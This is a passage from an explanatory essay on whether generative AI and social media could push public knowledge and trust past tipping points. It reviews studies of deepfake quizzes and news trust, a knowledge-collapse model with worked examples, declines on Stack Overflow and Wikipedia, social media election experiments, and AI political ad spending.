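One reply to Ferrara is that people usually judge evidence by who vouches for it rather than by how it looks, and that a newspaper with a good name loses little when strangers post fakes. The best test of this is in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), by Campante, Durante and colleagues, who worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which employs one of them. In early 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes, which asked them either to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones or to identify the countries where news pictures had been taken. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, where guessing among the four choices would give 25%, and 88% in the other.

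The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall. Campante and colleagues had put this drop at 0.1 in a 2025 working paper. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper itself fell by about 0.02 from 2.9, while trust in Instagram and the tabloid *Bild* fell by about 0.05 from about 0.8. Because trust fell more for the less trusted outlets, readers also became a little better at telling good sources from bad.

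Their daily visits to the newspaper's site also rose by 2.5% in the first few days, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

Campante and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every outlet less reliable, but affects trustworthy outlets less than others. A trusted newspaper therefore becomes more valuable to readers even though its own reliability falls. In an extended version, outlets can spend money on being trustworthy, and rising misinformation generally leads them to spend more. This is the reverse of the lemons feedback, in which good producers leave the market.

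Ferrara similarly recommends that institutions move from trusting what looks authentic to trusting what arrives through procedures others can check, such as signed recordings and official channels. This evidence would lose little acceptance as fakes multiplied, so its producers, who in the model are the ones who never leave, would have little reason to stop producing it.

Relying on trusted sources has its own weaknesses, since they can lend credibility to fakes as well as to genuine evidence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment in which people rated the information in a deepfake as more reliable when a supposed witness seemed credible, though they thought the video just as likely to be fake. Sources can also be imitated, as in a Hong Kong fraud that Ferrara describes, where an employee made large transfers after a video meeting with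 fabricated versions of senior colleagues.

The newspaper's readers were also unusual, since about 94% were subscribers and nearly all already trusted it. The quiz had no effect on visits among light readers. In four of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23% to 33% of the people who had read no claim of fakery said they trusted the media, a level that reflects decades of decline. People who trust no outlet have none to turn to when they start to doubt what they see. In a polarized society, hostile groups may turn to different outlets.

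The people most exposed to this doubt are those with no reputation to rely on, such as a passer-by who films a police officer beating someone. The officer can call the video a deepfake, and she has no equipment to sign it cryptographically and perhaps no lawyer. Ferrara warns that the burden of proof will fall hardest on people like her. If acceptance of anonymous footage falls and people stop filming or sharing, that kind of evidence could pass a fold, a tipping point that is hard to reverse, even while newspapers and courts keep working.

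No one knows whether such people are giving up. Contributions to online knowledge sites have fallen, but contributors there have another reason to stop, because chatbots now answer many of the questions. News organizations could supply better evidence by recording how much amateur footage people send them, how much of it proves genuine, and how much they turn down for lack of proof. They could then see whether witnesses stop sending material after editors or audiences stop believing it.

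## When AI answers replace human learning

Even AI advice that is always correct could shrink public knowledge. A programmer who once spent an afternoon fixing a bug and then posted the solution online may now get a correct answer from a chatbot and post nothing. This saves her an afternoon, but the next programmer with that bug won't find her solution online. If many people do this, the general knowledge stock, which is the shared knowledge that a community has built up and must keep renewing, may run down.

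In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) worked out when a loss of knowledge would be gradual and when it would end in collapse. Their model has a fold, which they derive from people's incentives.

### Knowledge as a by-product

In the model, every decision has a general part and a personal part. A doctor needs to know how a disease works, which is the same for all doctors, and what is wrong with her patient. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the personal part is worthless without the general part, because a doctor who notes every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

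When people decide how much effort to put into learning, they consider how much it will help them understand their own situation. Their effort also adds a little to the general knowledge that later members of their community share, but they ignore this because each addition is too small to benefit the person who makes it. For example, an engineer who traces a rare software fault gains mainly by fixing his own system, while a clear public write-up mostly helps others.

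The AI in the model gives advice only on the personal part. The better its advice, the less a person gains from learning, so she learns less. That is sensible for her, but the community then gets less new general knowledge, which it needs to replace knowledge that goes out of date as new diseases, treatments and financial products appear. A smaller stock of general knowledge also makes it less worthwhile to study one's own case, so the next generation learns even less, and this feedback produces the fold.

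The stock, X, measures how precisely the community knows the general facts. (It is 1 divided by the variance of the community's estimate.) In each period people add an amount S of new knowledge, and the facts drift at random with variance d. The next period's stock, X′, follows

1/X′ = 1/(X + S) + d.

The stock stays level when S = dX²/(1 − dX), which is the upkeep it needs.

The supply of new knowledge depends on how much effort people put into learning. A person gets the general part right with probability G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her reward for learning is proportional to that probability. The elasticity of effort, ε, is roughly the percentage by which her effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. If we ignore the small effect of a person's own effort on her precision, the supply is A·G(X)^ε. A grows with the number of people who pool their knowledge,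 and falls as AI improves because people then have less to gain by learning.

### Where the fold comes from

When X is small, G(X) is roughly proportional to √X, so supply is proportional to X^(ε/2), while upkeep is proportional to X². If the elasticity is below 4, supply shrinks more slowly than upkeep as the stock falls, so a community with very little knowledge produces more than upkeep requires and recovers. Better AI lowers the level at which the stock settles, but only gradually. If the elasticity is above 4, supply shrinks faster than upkeep, and a small stock dwindles to nothing, a state Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. A good steady state can exist alongside it, but disappears once AI accuracy passes a critical value.

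Suppose, purely for illustration, that the elasticity is 5 and the drift variance is 0.5. Upkeep is then 0.5X²/(1 − 0.5X) and supply is A·G(X)⁵. Setting them equal gives these results:

| A (falls as AI improves) | Stock settles near | Chance of getting the general part right | Starting stock below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.27 | 74% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 69% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 60% | 0.14 |
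| 4.5 | 0.56 | 55% | 0.21 |
| 4.3 | 0.46 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | Any stock collapses |

The good steady state disappears when A falls to about 4.2. Just above that value, people still get the general part right about 45% of the time. Just below it, the only steady state has no general knowledge. The last column shows a second danger, which grows as AI improves. A war or a funding crisis that pushed the stock down to 0.2 would do no lasting damage at A = 5 but would start a collapse at A = 4.5.

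With an elasticity of 5, effort responds very strongly to the reward for learning. A 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by 41%, and a 16% drop takes A from 10 to 4.2. If the elasticity were 2 and the stock started at the same 1.27, a 16% drop would lower the stock only to about 1.13.

The stock's long-run level jumps, but the stock can take a long time to reach the new level. If the stock has settled at 0.71 and A then falls from 5 to 4, the stock takes about 50 periods to halve. The model doesn't fix the length of a period, but if it were a year, that would be longer than most careers. The stock loses 5% in the first period but less than 1% per period by the time it nears 0.36, the level at which the good steady state disappeared. The decline would seem to be levelling off, although no steady state remained above zero.

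### Pooling, a cap and a moratorium

Acemoglu and colleagues propose three remedies. The only one with no drawback in their model is to pool human knowledge better, so that what one person learns reaches more people. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain summary of the research, gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples. In the worked example, doubling the number of people who share knowledge doubles A, which takes a community at A = 4 from certain collapse to a stock above 1.1. But the AI accuracy that large communities can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of their size, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount.

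The other two remedies limit AI. In the model, more accurate advice can make people better off at first, but beyond some level the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain. A regulator could hold accuracy at the best level by having noise added to the AI's recommendations. With an elasticity of 5 and a very large community, that level is five-sixths of the critical accuracy at which the fold occurs.

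If the stock has already fallen too far, a cap alone fails, and the regulator must first impose a temporary moratorium on AI advice. Suppose A is 10 without AI and 5 under the cap, and the stock has fallen to 0.10. Under the cap, the stock would keep falling, because the threshold at A = 5 is 0.14. Without AI, it rises past 0.14 after about eight periods, and the regulator can then switch to the cap.

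Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone could impose these limits. No company gains by making its product worse, accuracy has too many dimensions to specify easily in a rule, and governments can't easily check compliance abroad. They consider limits within single professions more realistic, but prefer better pooling. A cap would certainly make today's medical or financial decisions worse, while its benefit depends on an elasticity that nobody has estimated. Pooling would be useful at any elasticity.

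### Disputes over the assumptions

Kallel and El Louadi's most serious objection is the lack of an estimate for the elasticity, because its value determines whether knowledge declines gradually or collapses. They expect it to differ widely between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers need licences, face lawsuits and care about their reputations, so they probably won't stop learning because a machine gives good answers. People who learn something only to get a task done might stop. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, and cite the mandatory years of medical training as lowering the elasticity. A society could lose general knowledge in some fields and keep it in others, and the loss would look gradual in any national average.

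Kallel and El Louadi suggest estimating the elasticity by tracking firms or teams that receive AI assistants at different times and measuring how much each continues to contribute publicly. They warn that this would capture only the short-run response. Habits and training requirements may take years to change, so a reassuring early estimate could be too low.

Their next objection is that AI may produce general knowledge. The baseline model excludes this possibility, but AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has already added to what every biologist can look up. AI systems also contribute to mathematics. AI can also raise the public value of human effort, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues tested a version of the model in which machines add a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. In that version,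 a zero stock of general knowledge is no longer a steady state, although more accurate personal advice still lowers the stock.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In the model, successive generations are identical, and each learns only for its own benefit. Real generations overlap, and some older experts spend their time teaching apprentices and correcting what others publish. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in human evolution, who stopped having children but helped their descendants survive. AI advice doesn't take away these experts' reasons to work, so they would keep supplying general knowledge after novices had stopped.

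In the worked example, a small fixed supply, whether from old experts or from machines, is enough to remove the fold. Suppose it is 0.01 per period, under 3% of what the whole community supplies at A = 5. As A falls from 5 to 4 to 3, the stock then settles at 0.74, 0.47 and 0.24, without a jump. The fold is easy to remove here because the elasticity of 5 is only just above 4. At an elasticity of 10, the same supply would leave a fold in place.

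Experts are a less dependable source than the objection implies, because they all start as novices. If AI discourages today's novices, there will be fewer experts in 30 years, and their contribution will shrink along with everyone else's. Zero would then be a steady state again, because the experts' contribution would no longer be fixed. Robbins points out that the paper itself cites research by the economist Enrique Ide on this risk, in which automating entry-level work interrupts the passing of know-how from experts to beginners. Experts would therefore only delay the collapse by a generation or so, unless institutions keep training people.

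Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may put the effort AI saves them into harder problems and then share the solutions. Studies of customer support and professional writing found that AI made workers faster, but did not establish what they did with the time saved. If people mostly used that time for new public work, the mechanism would fail.

One test that Kallel and El Louadi propose would not settle the matter. They expect AI advice to deteriorate where general knowledge has collapsed, and they call this the most distinctive prediction of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. But in that model's equations, AI accuracy is fixed, whatever the stock of general knowledge. After a collapse, the advice is still accurate but useless, because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

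That result assumes that people must supply the general knowledge themselves. Today's chatbots explain how a disease works as readily as they interpret a patient's symptoms. If they keep doing both reliably, decisions could stay good while human knowledge shrank, and the harm would be that people could no longer tell when the chatbots were wrong.

### When AI learns from its own influence

AI systems also learn from text that earlier AI systems wrote or shaped. In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually degrade, losing the rarer kinds of material first. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as only an analogy for knowledge collapse, since model collapse is a statistical effect of training and knowledge collapse depends on human incentives.

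In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modeled a feedback loop between people's beliefs and an AI system's output. Each person starts with one piece of evidence about a fact, then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to. The AI forms its own average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back to them. Its next output is ρ times its current output plus (1 − ρ) times the current average of people's beliefs, so the AI updates faster when ρ is lower.

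Suppose that two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and that links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. Without AI, the majority's evidence gets 76% of the weight in the shared belief, rather than its fair share of 67%, because its members mostly hear one another. Suppose everyone then gives 30% of the weight, each time they update their beliefs, to an AI system trained on both groups in proportion to their size. If the AI updates slowly (ρ = 0.9), the majority's weight falls to 68%. If it updates quickly (ρ = 0.1), the majority's weight falls only to 71%, because the AI keeps absorbing beliefs that the majority has already skewed.

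The researchers proved that there is a critical speed at which the AI updates. Below it, a range of training weights improves on having no AI in all the societies they considered, however much people rely on the AI. Above it, there is essentially no such range. The critical speed is a threshold in what a designer can guarantee without knowing the society in detail. Beliefs always converge on a single value that changes smoothly with the updating speed, so the threshold isn't a fold.

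The same paper qualifies the advice to pool knowledge. Separate systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, were always better than no system, and replacing them with a single global system made beliefs worse on at least one topic. In the knowledge-collapse model, by contrast, a larger pool of knowledge is always better because it contains only what people have learned for themselves. Whether a chatbot used by a billion people pools knowledge well may depend on how much of its training material comes from people it has already influenced.

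Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, combined several loops in a model of an online archive such as Wikipedia. Five quantities change together: the archive's size and quality, the skill of AI models, the skill of people, and the number of questions people ask AI. The archive's size, K, changes at the rate

α_H·H + α_A·Q·g − δK.

Here H is human skill, Q is the number of questions people ask AI, and g is the share of AI material that editors or reviewers accept. The two α coefficients set how much people and AI contribute, and δ is the rate at which material goes out of date. People learn from the archive and from AI, AI learns from the archive and from user feedback, and people with less skill ask AI more questions.

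In Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations, the archive's quality, human skill and AI skill all fared well when people wrote most of the material and learned mainly from the archive. All three declined together when AI wrote most of the material and people learned mainly from AI. Nettasinghe and Zhao report that stricter screening of AI material prevented this decline. But in that run they also made human contributions five times as large and cut AI's by two-fifths, so it doesn't show whether screening alone would have been enough.

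The paper describes the boundaries between these outcomes as tipping points. All nine of its main simulations started from the same values, with different settings in each. It would be evidence of a fold if two simulations with identical settings but different starting values ended in different places.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, provides the best data on whether this is happening. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow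 had dropped by 25% relative to the other sites. The drop averaged only 15% over the six months because it grew as more people started using ChatGPT.

Weekly posts on the site had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or by roughly 7,000 a year. They then fell by another 20,000 in six months, of which the old trend would explain about 3,500. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024.

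How much this harms general knowledge depends on which questions have gone. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, posted between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to under 7% three years after it, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined mostly in subjects with plenty of older material for AI to learn from. Questions about OpenAI's programming interface, on which little material existed before 2022, grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total.

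This is fairly good news for general knowledge, because an easy question usually has an answer on the site already, and maintaining that knowledge depends on solving new problems. The share of advanced questions has risen, but their number seems to have fallen. If they were 15% of the total in November 2022 and 54% in December 2024, their number fell from about 16,300 to 13,800 a month. The 13,800 is probably too high, since the share had not yet reached 54% by then. The number of easy questions has fallen far more.

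Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines in posting among newcomers and people with more than 100 previous posts, and no significant change in the votes that posts received.

### Loss or migration

Questions that disappear from one site may have moved to another. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that offer advice on subjects such as law, personal finance and medicine with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting, where a chatbot is a poor substitute for other people. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human posting, so the researchers also ran AI-text detectors on the posts. The share of AI-written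 posts grew only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, too little to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. At some of these dates they found apparent effects as large as any in the published studies, because posting trends in different types of community were already diverging. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after the release, but they had been shrinking at about that rate beforehand. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore think that existing trends alone could account for the published estimates, including the 25% for Stack Overflow. That seems unlikely for Stack Overflow, because its decline steepened so sharply within six months. Reddit's advice communities may differ because people may go there for sympathy or several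 opinions as well as facts.

The missing programming questions more likely went to private chats. Kallel and El Louadi note that the Stack Overflow figures don't show whether people have stopped reasoning through problems or now do it in chats and company documents that outsiders can't see. A solution that stays in a private chat is lost to the general knowledge stock, however much the user learned. An AI company can still pass the solution on to other users if it trains its models on the chat, and the model then pools solutions as the public site used to. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn, the company owns those data, so competitors and researchers can't build on them, and nobody outside can check the answers as readers of a public forum can.

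Neither explanation establishes whether a fold exists. The Stack Overflow data are counts of contributions, which are closer to S than to X in the knowledge-collapse model. A fall in S would be harmless if programmers had been contributing more than was needed to maintain their shared knowledge, but no one has measured how much is needed. Estimating the elasticity would also require knowing how far the reward for learning has dropped, because a 76.5% fall in questions could be a weak response to a large drop or a strong response to a small one.

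### Wikipedia's readers and writers

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote, found that articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost readers after its release, relative to other articles. These articles also seemed to receive fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive. In their paper on knowledge collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that both reading and writing declined, but it did not establish a decline in writing.

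Other studies have found small effects on readership. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports slightly fewer views in some scientific categories in the second half of 2024, with no clear link to AI. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes University of Washington research in which Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results, cut visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. By contrast, Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which the same summaries increased comments by 12% in Reddit communities that appear in Google's results.

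Readers matter to the stock of public knowledge because some of them become editors. If losing readers means losing future editors, contributions would fall only after a delay, and a small early effect on edits would not reliably predict the eventual effect.

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the archive-size equation of their model to Wikipedia's monthly figures for the 33 months before and the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the coefficient for AI contributions rose from nearly zero to 0.96. They interpret this as AI material partly replacing human work, the pattern that led to decline in their simulations.

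The data can't support that much. The equation needs the number of questions people ask AI and the amount of AI material that editors let in, and Wikipedia publishes neither. Nettasinghe and Zhao used page views in place of the number of questions and assumed values for how much AI material editors let in. The AI coefficient therefore includes any new pages whose number rises and falls with Wikipedia's readership and not with its number of active editors, whether people or AI wrote them. Running AI-text detectors on the new pages, as other researchers have done for the web, would test the interpretation directly.

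## What studies of social media and elections have measured

People have used chatbots in large numbers for only four years, too short a time to show much about how any harm develops. The nearest large precedent is social media, which changed where billions of people get their news. Critics blamed it for false beliefs and polarization, and researchers have tested these claims on tens of thousands of users during real elections. In most of these experiments, changing people's feeds for weeks or months had little effect on their political views. But each experiment changed the feeds of a small share of users and left the rest unchanged, so the results may not hold for a change that reaches a whole society.

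### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let academics change what randomly chosen volunteers saw on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Some kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Others saw the newest posts first for three months. The second group spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and their dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

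Many of the same researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of another group of Facebook users. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They ended up knowing less about current events, but their attitudes stayed the same.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. Treated users saw more content from sources on the other political side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large effect.

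In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) had some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarization, turnout and whether people thought the election legitimate were all close to zero.

In an experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks became less polarized on political issues but also knew less about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar loss of knowledge during the 2022 French presidential election. An experiment that reduces people's exposure to a feed takes away true reports along with false ones.

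### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 feed experiments removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years. If those years had already shaped their opinions and their choice of accounts to follow, three months without it might change little. A null result could mean that the algorithm has no effect, or that its effect lasts after people stop using it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

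Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's feed algorithm made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They detected no effect on which party users identified with. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on opinions. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts, demoted those of traditional news outlets and led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those activists after it was switched off, so their feeds did not return to what they had been.

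This is a form of hysteresis in individuals, with the list of followed accounts preserving the feed's past influence. It doesn't require a fold, since each new account could add a little influence without any jump. The evidence for the asymmetry is limited because people who started on the chronological feed may differ from those who started on the algorithmic one. Still, this evidence undermines the most comforting reading of the 2020 results. If a feed's influence accumulates through choices that people rarely revisit, an experiment that removes the feed will understate its effect.

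### Changing what the algorithm rewards

Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder the algorithm's feed without the platform's help. In a ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in people's feeds. Affective polarization rose in people who saw more of these posts and fell in people who saw fewer, according to a summary in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025).

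Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of these tests. They assigned 9,386 people to a normal feed or one of five alternatives across Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted articles from 95 credible news sources.

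Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants' trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Their knowledge of the news did not improve, even in the group that received extra news.

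Piccardi's team found a 2.1-point change in the same gap in ten days, and Stray's found 1.5 points in six months. Different posts and platforms could account for the difference, but the two results together don't suggest that the effect keeps growing with longer exposure. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, also found that brief exposure to slanted YouTube recommendations changed attitudes little compared with balanced ones, in three experiments on gun control and the minimum wage.

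### Who sees the false stories

These effects may be small partly because most people see few false stories. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 1% of the registered voters it studied on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* likewise describes political falsehoods as a tiny part of what circulates, though they are more common at the fringes.

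An experiment on ordinary users reduces exposure that is already close to zero, so it reveals little about heavy users, who have the highest exposure and among whom a threshold would be easiest to see. Heavy users are also unusual people, so their beliefs may shape what they read more than the reverse.

Researchers still disagree about whether misinformation is a cause of deeper problems, such as mistrust, or only a symptom. MediaWell's *Information and Democracy at the Algorithmic Frontier* (2026), a reading list from the Social Science Research Council, describes an exchange among psychologists in which Altay and Mercier call it a symptom and Tay and colleagues reply that it is both. If it is only a symptom, adding false content would do little harm to a trusting public. If it is both, mistrustful people seek out falsehoods that make them more mistrustful, which is the kind of feedback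 a fold requires. That feedback would also have to be strong, and a small average effect of exposure gives some reason to doubt that it is, at least for most people.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that the effects vary. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 articles. In autocracies and new democracies, studies often linked digital media to more political participation and news consumption. In established democracies, they more often linked it to populism, polarization and falling political trust. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared affective polarization in several wealthy countries over four decades. It rose fastest in the United States and fell in some of the others, though the internet spread in all of them. So the same amount of social media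 doesn't produce the same amount of polarization everywhere, and a threshold measured in one country might not exist in another.

### Why individual experiments can't find a threshold

Randomly assigning individuals is the best way to measure how a change affects a person whose surroundings stay the same, but a tipping point arises because the surroundings change too. In the invented society described earlier, people stop checking what they read once too much of it is false, and then pass false items on to others. If researchers showed a small random group one extra percentage point of false items from outside, the rest of the public would go on as before, so the amount of false material that people pass on would hardly change. The table compares this result with what happens when everyone gets the extra point.

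| False items from outside, before the change | Extra people per 100 who give up when a small group gets one more point | Extra people per 100 who give up when everyone gets one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 14% | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 1.9 | 89 |

In every row, the experiment correctly measures the slope of the curve at the present point, for one person in an unchanged society. In the last row that slope is modest, but the same change would push the whole public past a tipping point.

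Repeating the experiment as false material increases would show the slope getting steeper, but the slope also gets steeper on an ordinary S-curve that has no fold. To tell the two apart, researchers also need to measure how much each person who gives up adds to the false items everyone else sees, which experiments on individuals miss. In the invented society, each person in 100 who gives up adds 0.4 percentage points. The fold comes when one extra point of false items makes 2.5 more people in 100 give up, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, and each round of giving up then causes another just as large.

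On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, researchers randomized messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages brought out about 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 through friends, so more than four-fifths of the effect was indirect. The indirect effect came only through close friends, and the polls closed before it could spread much further. People may also spread falsehoods less readily than voting, which is visible and respectable.

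A platform-wide change would also alter what people post. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel. Posts picked by the engagement-based algorithm left them warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. Milli's team points out that the 2020 experiments could not capture a slower effect, where writers learn what the algorithm rewards and produce more of it. A politician has no reason to change her tone because a few thousand volunteers see a different feed, but she might if all her followers did.

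Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study. They expect their reranking to work better if a platform adopted it for everyone, since less polarized people share less polarizing posts and writers would adapt. This prediction is plausible but untested. Adoption by a whole platform could also weaken the effect, for example if writers who depend on outrage took their audiences to another site.

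### When a platform arrives everywhere at once

Studies of a platform's staggered arrival come closer to the right test, because a whole community gets the platform at once. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then expanded to other colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that had just received Facebook with students at colleges that had not yet received it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

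The French deactivation study pooled its result with those of earlier deactivation experiments and found that leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges found a larger effect, perhaps because students joined along with their friends, while someone who quits alone still lives among people who use the platform. The comparison is loose because the two estimates use different measures and Facebook had no news feed in 2004. The arrival study also concerns mental health, which is only a rough guide to effects on public knowledge.

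The best evidence on trust comes from the spread of fast mobile internet, which people use for social media and other things. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined maps of mobile coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As coverage expanded, approval of governments fell, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them.

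Some of that approval was lost for good reason, because people with coverage became more aware of real corruption, including the offshore dealings revealed by the Panama Papers. A survey that measured only trust would make this look like epistemic harm.

Studies that compare places where a service arrived at different times also have weaknesses. Platforms and phone companies choose where to go first, so the places that got the service early may already have been changing differently from the rest. People in places without the service hear from people who have it, which makes the measured effect too small. Averaging over hundreds of places can hide a jump in a few of them. It can also suggest a threshold that exists in none of them, as Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues showed with pooled data. If the tipping point occurs in a national conversation, comparing colleges won't reveal it.

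Some platforms have also made changes for all users at once. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter removed many accounts. Such changes avoid the problem of the unchanged network, but they leave no unaffected group for comparison, and in this case the attack itself may have changed opinions in the same week. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* also notes that banned users may move to less regulated platforms and see more radical material there, so data from Twitter alone could show an improvement even if the wider public was no better off.

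### AI in the 2024 and 2026 elections

In January 2024, a robocall used an AI-generated fake of President Biden's voice. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Few similar cases followed, although many people had expected AI-generated fakes to disrupt that year's US election. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and one about hurricane relief.

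Spending on AI-generated political ads then rose from almost nothing to well over $100 million in one election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign advertising, had found at least 164 AI-made ads by early September 2026, with $80 million spent on them (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By mid-October it had found 220, with $137 million spent, compared with about $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the vote and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that AI had made them.

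These are minimum figures, since nobody can recognize every AI-made ad. They are also small compared with total campaign spending. In the two weeks to October 11 alone, advertisers spent about $463 million on US Senate races, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

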